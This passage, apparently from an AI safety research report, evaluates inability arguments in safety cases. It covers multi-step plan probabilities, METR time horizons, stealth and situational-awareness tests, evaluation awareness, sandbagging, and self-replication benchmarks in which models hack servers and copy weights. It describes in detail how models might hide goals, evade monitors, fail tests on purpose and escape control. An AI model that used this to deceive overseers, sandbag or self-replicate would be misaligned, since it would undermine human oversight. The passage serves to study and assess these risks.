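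These figures are correct only if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the others. Real steps are probably correlated, because a model that understands the company's systems well will tend to do well at most steps, and one that has misunderstood them will tend to do badly at most. Suppose that in half of all attempts the model succeeds at every step, and in the other half it succeeds at each step only 80% of the time. Its average success rate per step is still 90%, but the whole plan now succeeds about 53% of the time, almost twice as often as it would if the steps were independent. If the steps were perfectly correlated, the model would either pass all of them or fail all of them, and the plan would succeed 90% of the time. A developer who measures the average success rate and raises it to the twelfth power could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

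Correlation between the first and second tries has the opposite effect. If a model fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it will probably fail again, so a retry adds little. In the extreme case, the retry adds nothing and the chance of success goes back to 28%. A developer therefore needs to know why the model fails before it can say which way correlation moves the result.

Anthropic's argument that it would stop a misaligned model also depends on a chain of claims all being true. For most kinds of reversible harm from its own internal use of the models, the company argues that a model would probably make several attempts, that many would happen where monitoring covers them, that the monitoring would detect at least one, and that staff would then limit the harm. If these four claims were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would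 be only about 66%.

The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. If someone describes the same 12-step plan in 24 steps and still gives each step a 90% chance, the total falls from 28% to 8%. But splitting a step into two equally hard halves should give each half a success rate of about 95%, which brings the total back to 28%. A long list of requirements can make a catastrophe look less likely than it is unless the developer has measured how often the model meets each one.

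Even if the numbers are right, a 28% chance of success is far too high for a safety argument about catastrophe. At 90% per step, with no retries, a plan would need more than 130 independent steps before its chance of success fell below one in a million. A single required step that the model almost always fails is much more reassuring. If the model has only a 1% chance of surviving an investigation, and every version of the plan requires it to survive one, its overall chance of success cannot exceed 1%, however well it does the other steps. METR's finding about investigations is closer to this kind of evidence than sub-claim 4.5, though METR did not give a probability.

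The argument that a plan has too many moderately difficult steps for a model to complete can also weaken quickly as models improve. If a model's success rate at each of the twelve steps rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing the plan rises from 28% to 54%, even without retries. Someone who looked only at the individual steps might think the model had improved only slightly.

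## Long-horizon planning and reliable autonomous work

The success rates in those twelve-step plans were only illustrations. To make the argument about a real model, a developer needs to know how reliably it completes long tasks without help. The reasoning is that a catastrophic plan takes a lot of connected work, which a model could not complete if it loses track of long projects or makes mistakes it doesn't notice. This reliability matters most for escape and lasting rogue deployment, which require the model to keep an operation running for weeks.

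### The unreliability argument for Claude Opus 4

This reasoning is an important part of Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report. The company found that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors once a task required more than tens of minutes of independent work, even when programming in small codebases, where Anthropic had tried hardest to get its best performance. Opus 4 sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong and called functions that did not exist. It also tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up, an error that would make it harder for the model to get money of its own.

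Anthropic inferred that Opus 4 would struggle with plans with many steps, especially if it had to hide its intentions throughout. It expected the model to fail visibly and often enough that staff would notice a tendency towards sabotage and add safeguards. This argument applies mainly to long plans, because a single harmful action gives the model few chances to make a visible mistake and staff little warning.

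Anthropic also considered whether Opus 4 might be faking its unreliability, and thought this very unlikely. The company had trained the model hard to be dependable, and it would be difficult for the model to underperform despite that training. Faking would also have been a poor strategy, because people give an unreliable model less work and less access. Finally, Opus 4 fitted a pattern of gradual improvement from one model to the next, whereas faking would have required models to go quickly from being truly unreliable to being both reliable and able to hide it. This last argument is weaker when models improve fast, because a sudden jump in real ability is then less surprising.

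### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is a more exact measure than "tens of minutes". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it with a set of 170 tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average, and they usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, a type of average that gives less weight to unusually slow attempts. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On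 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The number α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). METR finds the 80% horizon on the same curve, where *p* is 80%.

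A time horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long a model can run by itself. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures, published in November. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, whereas METR's first dataset showed them doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

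METR needed the harder tasks because models could already do nearly all of the old ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) reported that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally. An argument that a model's time horizon is too short for some plan is weak when the upper end of the interval is more than five times the estimate.

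The human times are uncertain too. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. The people it timed knew little about each project beforehand. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so someone who knows the project well might finish a 27-hour task much faster. In a separate note on the method's limits, METR (2026) acknowledged that top engineers would be faster than the people it hired. It also explained that it excludes failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and that including those attempts would make the tasks look longer.

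ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much these choices matter. Including the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A developer who wants to show that a model is incapable should use the top of the range, since the argument fails if the model is better than the estimate.

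Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. There could be another range where difficulty hardly increases among tasks longer than any METR has tested, in which case a model that could manage a week-long plan might soon manage a much longer one.

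### From 50% to higher reliability

A 50% horizon does not show how long a task can be before a model stops being dependable. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work this out. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon *h* is its half-life:

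P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Solving for the task length gives t = h × log₂(1/p). On this assumption, a model with a 27-hour horizon, which can do more than three days of skilled work half the time, would complete tasks of about 8.7 hours 80% of the time (27 × 0.322). To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to keep to tasks of about 23 minutes (27 × 0.0145 hours).

Ord found that a constant failure rate (the half-life model) explained METR's original results well, but it overestimates the 80% horizons of some later models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. For o3, it predicts about 30 minutes, and METR measured 20.

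In February 2026 Ord concluded that the failure rate probably isn't constant. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added one parameter, *k*, to the model:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If *k* is 1, this is the same as the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, an agent's chance of failing in each minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model he examined, usually around 0.6, and that it had changed little over the years. The table applies both versions to a model with a 27-hour horizon, and assumes that *k* is still 0.6 in the second.

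| | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 99% success | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Task length at 50% success | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Chance of completing a 160-hour task | 1.6% | 13% |

With a declining failure rate, the model is less dependable on short tasks but about eight times as likely to finish a month of full-time work. The bottom row matters most for a safety case about long plans. A 99% horizon of a minute or two is not reassuring, because the same curve gives the model a better chance at a very long project. People still seem to have an advantage on long tasks. Hamilton's value of *k* for humans was about 0.37, so a person with the same 27-hour horizon would finish the 160-hour task about 26% of the time.

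Nobody knows whether METR's curve or Hamilton's is right at the extremes. Ord reports that METR's curve fits the data slightly better, yet it gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Estimates for tasks much longer than the 50% horizon, which an inability argument needs, have a similar problem.

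The failure rate may appear to decline because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model consistently succeeds or fails on many tasks, the ones it finds hard account for most failures at short lengths, and the average success rate falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. A 50% horizon is then a poor guide to whether the model would succeed at a particular plan, since it might succeed at one 27-hour plan nearly every time and at another almost never.

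### Open-ended work

METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly self-contained software tasks that a computer can score. Keeping a secret operation going for weeks would be messier. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

Models' abilities also vary between types of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. If the same gap existed now, a 27-hour software horizon would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes of this kind of work. That might hold back an escaped model that had to use websites designed for people, but it would matter less for a model running a rogue deployment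 inside an AI company, where most of the work is programming.

The November results suggest that models are still weaker at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

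*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a broader test of open-ended work. AI agents receive real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

At that time, a developer could reasonably have claimed that agents almost never completed open-ended professional work. But the result is more than a year old and time horizons have grown rapidly since, so a developer would need a new result to make the same claim about current models. The index also doesn't test for stealth, and its tasks come with a clear brief from a freelance client, whereas a model pursuing its own plan would have to define its own tasks.

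*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real workplaces. Naam compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons, which he estimated from the same models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A separate comparison for September 2026 implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

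These data are useful for an inability argument because the work took place inside AI companies, where a rogue deployment would also begin. But part of the gap may come from the requests rather than the models. One objection Naam discusses is that some tasks may have been impossible. If a quarter of the requests at a given length were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at that length. The long horizons in his comparison are also estimates from other tests, not METR measurements of those models.

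### Whether failure at assigned tasks predicts failure at harmful ones

All of these results come from tasks that people assigned, but a model that fails at them is likely to fail at similar harmful tasks too. Both need the same basic skills, such as writing working code, remembering what has already been done and noticing mistakes. Developers also train models far more for useful work than for sabotage, and a saboteur has to avoid attention. If a model cannot keep a complicated computer service running for a month with permission and full access to the error messages, it is very unlikely to do so in secret.

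This reasoning is strongest when the harmful plan contains the assigned task, as in that example, and weaker when the model can choose how to cause harm. Testers choose the tasks they measure, but a misaligned model could look for a plan that uses only its strengths. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the medium-length tasks and always failed on another third, so its average success rate would badly underestimate its chances if it could pick from the tasks it always completed. To choose this way, a model would need to know what it is good at. METR found that Anthropic's models could barely tell workable strategies from unworkable ones, which suggests that in early 2026 they did not reliably know their own strengths.

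Some harmful plans also take a long time in total but consist of short, independent tasks. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since different people or copies of a model could do them independently. Diffuse sandbagging is similar, because a model that does slightly worse work on each of a thousand safety experiments never has to manage a project longer than one experiment. Poor performance on long tasks is therefore no evidence against this pathway, even if the harm builds up over a year.

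The standard for success may be lower for harmful tasks as well. A freelance project fails if the judges think a professional did it better, but malicious code can be ugly and still work. Tests of ordinary work also have rules that an attacker can ignore. METR's reviewers look for runs in which a model cheated to get a high score, and they correct the scores where necessary. That is the right way to measure useful ability, but a model that fails a task because it took a forbidden shortcut may have shown a skill that matters for sabotage.

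An inability argument based on long tasks is most convincing when the model falls far short of what a catastrophic plan would require. METR made this kind of argument in late 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for dangers such as AI systems copying themselves beyond human control. It had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were very unlikely to produce even early signs of these dangers unless progress departed sharply from its trend. METR updated that judgement for the new model and limited it to the following six months.

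The gap is smaller for models that can do several days of skilled work, and the choice of test matters more. A developer worried about rogue deployments could build a realistic copy of its own systems and ask the model to keep unauthorised agents running there for several weeks. The model would choose its own method and could work with other instances of itself, and the testers would count forbidden shortcuts as successes. Consistent failure under those conditions would be much stronger evidence of inability than a low score on freelance projects.

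## Situational awareness and the ability to act unnoticed

A misaligned model could be very good at long projects and still fail because somebody notices what it is doing. This weakness would affect all eight of Anthropic's pathways.

To escape notice, a model has to understand its own circumstances. A model that wants to sabotage a safety experiment unnoticed, for example, has to know that it is an AI system, that people check its work, and that they would probably retrain it or stop using it if they discovered its aims. It also has to know whether the experiment is real, because developers test models in many simulated situations. A misaligned model that can't tell a simulation from real work will probably give itself away in a simulation, before it can do any damage.

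Causing lasting harm takes more situational awareness than committing a single bad act. A model can delete a database without knowing anything about itself, but if people find the damage the same day, they will restore a backup and withdraw the model. To cause harm that can't be quickly undone, a model usually has to know what people monitor and what would make them suspicious.

### Scheming inability in 2024

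In 2024, Balesni and colleagues made this idea more precise by defining an ability called scheming reasoning. A model shows this ability if, when it has a goal and a strong incentive to scheme for it, it realises that people with opposing goals oversee it and can therefore affect whether it succeeds. It must then decide to play along for now, to evade or disable the oversight, or to change those people's goals, and it must be able to act on that decision. They consider this ability a prerequisite for any harm through scheming.

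Balesni and colleagues also distinguished three forms of scheming reasoning by how easily people could detect it. Visible reasoning appears in the model's output, where a monitor can easily spot it. Obfuscated reasoning also appears there, but a monitor could miss it. Hidden reasoning does not appear in the output. At the time, they thought frontier models were on the verge of scheming reasoning, but only in a form that people could oversee with dedicated effort.

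A developer who uses this argument has to assume that the tests cover every relevant ability, resemble real use and draw out the model's best performance. Balesni and colleagues also point out that a model could cause this kind of catastrophe without being capable of scheming, because a person or another AI system could fine-tune it to carry out a harmful plan that it could never have devised.

### Google DeepMind's tests

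In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an argument of this kind about Gemini 2.5 Pro, covering sabotage of code, research and decisions. They claimed that a model would need the stealth of a top human operator. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* called this an intuitive analogy rather than evidence. The analogy also assumes that people will check AI systems as carefully as they check employees, although an AI system can produce far more work than anyone has time to read.

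Phuong and colleagues built eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives an example of each. In an awareness test called Max Tokens, the agent has a task that needs a long answer, but a setting in its configuration file keeps its answers short. It passes only if it notices the limit and changes the setting. In a stealth test called Strategic Rule Breaking, the agent answers customer support tickets and could work faster by ignoring some rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and deducts points for them, so the agent must understand the checks to get a high score.

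The reviewers count only about three distinct tests among the eleven for situational awareness. Nine follow the same pattern as Max Tokens, in which the model has to realise that it must edit a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. A model could also fail the tests because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. Most of the tests last a single session, so they don't measure what an agent would learn over weeks of work with a memory. A deployed agent also may not need to work out where it is running, because that information may be in its instructions and the documents it reads.

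The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave the argument real support. In one, the model must conceal a series of actions, and in the other it must get past an automated monitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. Failure at Strategic Rule Breaking is weaker evidence, because a model that plans badly would also fail. The decision sabotage test counted slightly against the argument, since models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. However, this test measures persuasion more than stealth. Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

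### Later scores

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. Overall, it did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models, but it scored clearly higher on two awareness challenges and much lower on one stealth challenge.

Outside testers had also found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. Since the testers had already found this worrying propensity, the company's reassurance depended heavily on the test scores, which makes the weaknesses that the reviewers identified more important.

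The transcripts give another reason to doubt the awareness scores. In several, Gemini 3 Pro showed that it knew it was a language model in an artificial environment. In the test with the broken calculator, it considered repairing the calculator, but then reasoned that in environments like this one it is usually best to accept a tool's strange results, since a later check might depend on them. A model that followed this reasoning would fail the test because it recognised the kind of situation it was in, yet the evaluators would record a lack of situational awareness.

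Google published fewer details about the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in machine learning research and misalignment, but gave no scores and judged the model too inconsistent to reach Google's threshold.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind made stealth and situational awareness a formal part of its safety policy. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "tracked capability level", which a model reaches when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The standard for stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, which is lower than the top human level in the 2025 argument. Once a model reaches the tracked level, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from internal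 use, and add safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable. It may also accept the risk if the model is very unlikely to have harmful propensities, which is a judgement about disposition. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a blog post, objects that the definition is vague and that nobody outside the company can tell which tests would decide whether a model has reached the level.

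### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes early evidence of it. In 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus had spontaneously reasoned about being tested during an information retrieval task. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often identified their exact purpose.

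*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models with downloadable weights. For each one, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time on all six models, where guessing would get 50%. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, though part of that difference could be stylistic, and the result does not show that the models act on it.

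Other evidence suggests that recognising a test does change behaviour. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with a red-teaming version of the automated tester. When Gemini correctly recognised a scenario as a test, it typically acted more safely, though it sometimes misbehaved. The measured rates may therefore be lower than the rates in real use.

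Evaluation awareness weakens the argument that a model is unable to scheme. Recognising a test is part of situational awareness, so a model that does it reliably already has some of the ability it is claimed to lack. A misaligned model that recognises a test could also fail it on purpose.

### Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities

Anthropic has relied on a related claim since its first sabotage report. In October 2025, Anthropic gave it the heading "Weak Deception Capabilities on Complex Tasks". The *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. In the August 2026 risk report, this became Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate models and limit the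 harm they do.

Google DeepMind used its version of Claim 1 to argue that a misaligned model could not do severe harm. Anthropic mainly uses Claim 1 to interpret its other evidence. It has looked for dangerous goals in its models and found none, but this is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden them. At least four later claims in the August report seem to depend on Claim 1.

| Later claim | How it depends on Claim 1 |
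|---|---|
| Known misalignment would do little harm | Anthropic has seen no covert misbehaviour, which means little if models can hide it well |
| Severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models showed no sign of it, and Anthropic assumes that it would have noticed |
| Context-dependent misalignment would do little harm | Much of the reasoning is the same, with less confidence |
| Anthropic would probably stop a misaligned model in time | Monitoring has to detect at least one of the model's attempts |

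A small doubt about Claim 1 can therefore have a large effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is severely misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes the alignment assessment. Suppose also that the assessment catches 95% of misaligned models that are bad at hiding their misalignment, but only 20% of those that are good at it. If the developer is certain that the model is bad at hiding, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 0.6%. If there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model would be good at hiding, a pass lowers it only to about 1.4%, which is more than twice as high.

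The same figures also show why the claims in the table would tend to fail together. If the model turns out to be misaligned despite its clean result, the chance that it is good at hiding rises from 10% to 64%, because most misaligned models that are bad at hiding would have failed the assessment. Anthropic would then be relying on its monitoring to stop a model that is probably good at avoiding detection.

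### The evidence for the claim

Anthropic's February report has the fullest account of the evidence, all of it about Opus 4.6. In part, Anthropic reused a version of the unreliability argument it had made for Opus 4. Opus 4.6 still made careless mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files, so Anthropic doubted that it could hide its goals across many tests and monitored conversations. This evidence becomes weaker as models become more reliable.

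In SHADE-Arena, a more direct test, a model must complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic inferred that a model this skilled with a real hidden goal would almost certainly get caught. That is reasonable for a plan that needs repeated success, since the chance of succeeding five times in a row would be about 0.02% (0.18^5) if the attempts were independent. But 18% is not a low chance for a single harmful act, such as planting one back door. Opus 4.6 also scored higher than recent models, and Anthropic had not fine-tuned it to do its best at the task. Anthropic put little confidence in the result of a second test because it had so much trouble getting good performance on it.

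Anthropic also looked for reasoning that people cannot see. Opus 4.6 solved maths problems just as well when researchers replaced its written reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggests that the wording did not carry a hidden message. It could do only limited reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic concluded that the model was unlikely to be able to design a very complex sabotage plan in secret.

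Finally, Anthropic tested whether its auditing methods could catch models it had deliberately made misaligned. In one exercise, an automated auditor identified the problem in seven cases out of ten. One of the three it missed was a model that covertly did worse research, which could be mistaken for ordinary lack of ability. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. All of these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and only one exercise involved a serious effort by Anthropic to make the problem hard to find.

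METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It mainly disagreed about how much the alignment assessment could detect. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. It would also have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer has no such evidence before a release, or for a model that only its own staff use.

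### The circularity in tests for scheming

A model that fails a test may be unable to do the task, or it may be sandbagging. To infer inability from a low score, a developer needs three premises:

1. The model failed the test.
2. A model with the ability would have passed if it had tried.
3. This model tried.

A developer could defend the third premise for a chemistry test by arguing that the model cannot sandbag, citing its failures on tests of scheming reasoning. But this defence is circular for the scheming tests themselves, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge. To sandbag, a model has to recognise the test, understand that a high score would lead to restrictions, and fail convincingly. Tests of awareness and stealth are meant to measure much the same abilities.

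We would expect a low score both from a model with very little situational awareness and from a misaligned model with a great deal of it. A low score is evidence against the cases in between, where a model could pass but doesn't realise it has a reason to fail. The developer needs other evidence to tell the two extremes apart.

Training is one source of such evidence. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 to do well at maths and software engineering, so the model is unlikely to be able to sandbag on those tasks. Anthropic accepts that sandbagging is harder to rule out on tests of sabotage, for which it does not train its models. For those tests, it relies on general reasons to think its training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals, such as its experience with earlier models. These reasons concern the model's disposition, which should not matter to an inability argument. The reasoning is not strictly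 circular, however, because the reasons don't come from the sabotage tests.

A developer can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to fail. Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 3 Pro and found evaluation awareness but no sandbagging. This check works only if the model cannot plan to sandbag without writing the plan down, which is another claim about inability. That claim is easier to support, because a developer can measure unwritten reasoning on maths problems, where training rewards the model for doing its best. However, a limit on unwritten reasoning in maths may not apply to a decision to fail a test, which may take far less thought than a difficult proof.

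Balesni and colleagues describe a third approach, fine-tuning the model on examples of excellent performance at very similar tasks. A model that then does well on those examples would find it hard to pretend that it can't do the test. The examples have to be at least as good as the model's own best work, so examples from a model that was already sandbagging would be useless. They also have to suit the model's strengths. If every example solves a physics problem with algebra, a model that is better at running simulations may look less capable than it is. On tasks with many steps, the model's situation gradually drifts from the examples, so it might notice the difference and start to underperform. The reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case found that Google DeepMind had not applied any technique to rule out sandbagging.

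The last approach is to test models regularly as they become more capable, and to treat an unexpected fall or plateau in the scores as a warning. Like Anthropic's appeal to gradual improvement for Opus 4, this fails if a model suddenly acquires the ability to sandbag. It also requires developers to investigate the warnings. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and generally more capable model, did not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro's stealth and awareness scores, and in many cases scored lower. Sandbagging may not be the cause, since the tests are few and the scores vary. Google DeepMind's search of the transcripts offers some reassurance, but only if the model could not have decided to fail without writing it down.

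## Acquiring money, computing power and running copies

Even a model that hides its aims perfectly runs on computers that its developer can switch off. To get out of the developer's reach, it would have to run somewhere else, where someone would have to pay for the computing. Developers can therefore make an inability argument: if a model cannot get and keep computing power, an escaped copy would stop running when the first bill went unpaid, and it could never multiply into a large population. This argument applies directly to only two of Anthropic's eight pathways, escape and lasting rogue deployment.

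### Skills and affordances

An escaped model would need a copy of its weights, hardware to run them on, money, accounts that often require proof of identity, and a way to survive attempts to shut it down. It could get each of these through its own skill or through access someone has given it.

| What the model needs | As a skill | As an affordance |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | Getting around access controls | Permission to read the weights, or weights that anyone can download |
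| Hardware | Renting or breaking into a computer and getting the model to run on it | A cloud account that somebody has already set up |
| Money | Earning it or stealing it | A budget or a bank card |
| Proof of identity | Deceiving the check, or getting a person to help | An account whose owner has already passed the check |
| Survival | Keeping backups and moving in time | Many separate hosts, and nobody looking for the copies |

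Some of the limits on today's models are in the right-hand column. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to model weights as of May 2026, so a model using one employee's permissions would still have to persuade a second person. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had no publicly known rule of this kind. Such rules support a control argument, not an inability argument. If a developer has published a model's weights, the model doesn't have to steal them.

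### Tests of the separate abilities

METR ran the first systematic tests of this ability in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls it autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has it to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines, and change strategy when its current one fails. The definition leaves out stealing the weights so that it would still be useful if somebody leaked them.

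The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks, all of which they judged easier than surviving in the real world. When a model refused, a person edited its reply so it would continue, because the researchers were testing ability rather than willingness. All four agents found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up a figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. None completed any of the other eight tasks, such as setting up a language model on a rented server. One agent, asked to run a phishing attack on a consenting student, researched a different person with the same name. Some agents accidentally shut themselves down.

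Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate on their own. They warned that the tests could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models, or in the same models after fine-tuning.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) later built RepliBench, a larger benchmark with 20 groups of tasks covering four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power and money, getting a copy to run on new hardware, and keeping it running there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial companies use and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to install copies and keep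 them running.

*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that counts replication only if the copy persists and works in different computing environments, also found significant obstacles. Models lost track of earlier context, and groups of agents made poor decisions. In 2025, therefore, models most clearly lacked the ability to persist, and this is the inability that an argument about long-term survival depends on most.

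In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI cautions that even a perfect RepliBench score would not mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try. The tasks are simplified, and the model attempts them separately. One common scoring method also counts a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would pass about half of such tasks (1 − 0.93^10). This method is reasonable for buying computing power, since a failed purchase usually has minor consequences, but it overstates a model's ability on tasks where the first mistake would expose it.

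### Tests of the whole sequence

Researchers then began to test complete replication. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan and colleagues found that a fairly small open-weight model could copy itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the destination machine. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on tasks that included balancing the workload on a computer cluster. The smallest Llama 3.1 model never copied itself, while the largest did so in 80% of runs and made more than three copies in 40% of runs. Copying themselves was one way for these models to do the job, and they already had the access they needed, so they did not have to escape from anything.

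In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) removed that head start. Each agent had to break into a practice server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, start the model there, and check that it answered requests. Open-weight models copied themselves, while the closed models, which had no access to their own weights, copied the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B.

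| Model | What it copied | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |

The percentages leave out attempts in which the model refused, which was more than half of them for GPT-5.4.

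Opus 4 scored low because it had trouble transferring the model's weights, a file of about 119 gigabytes. It hacked the server and took full control in every attempt, but transferred the weights in only 22%. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, transferred them in 97%. A developer who had argued in 2025 that Opus 4 could not replicate would have been relying on its trouble with a routine engineering job.

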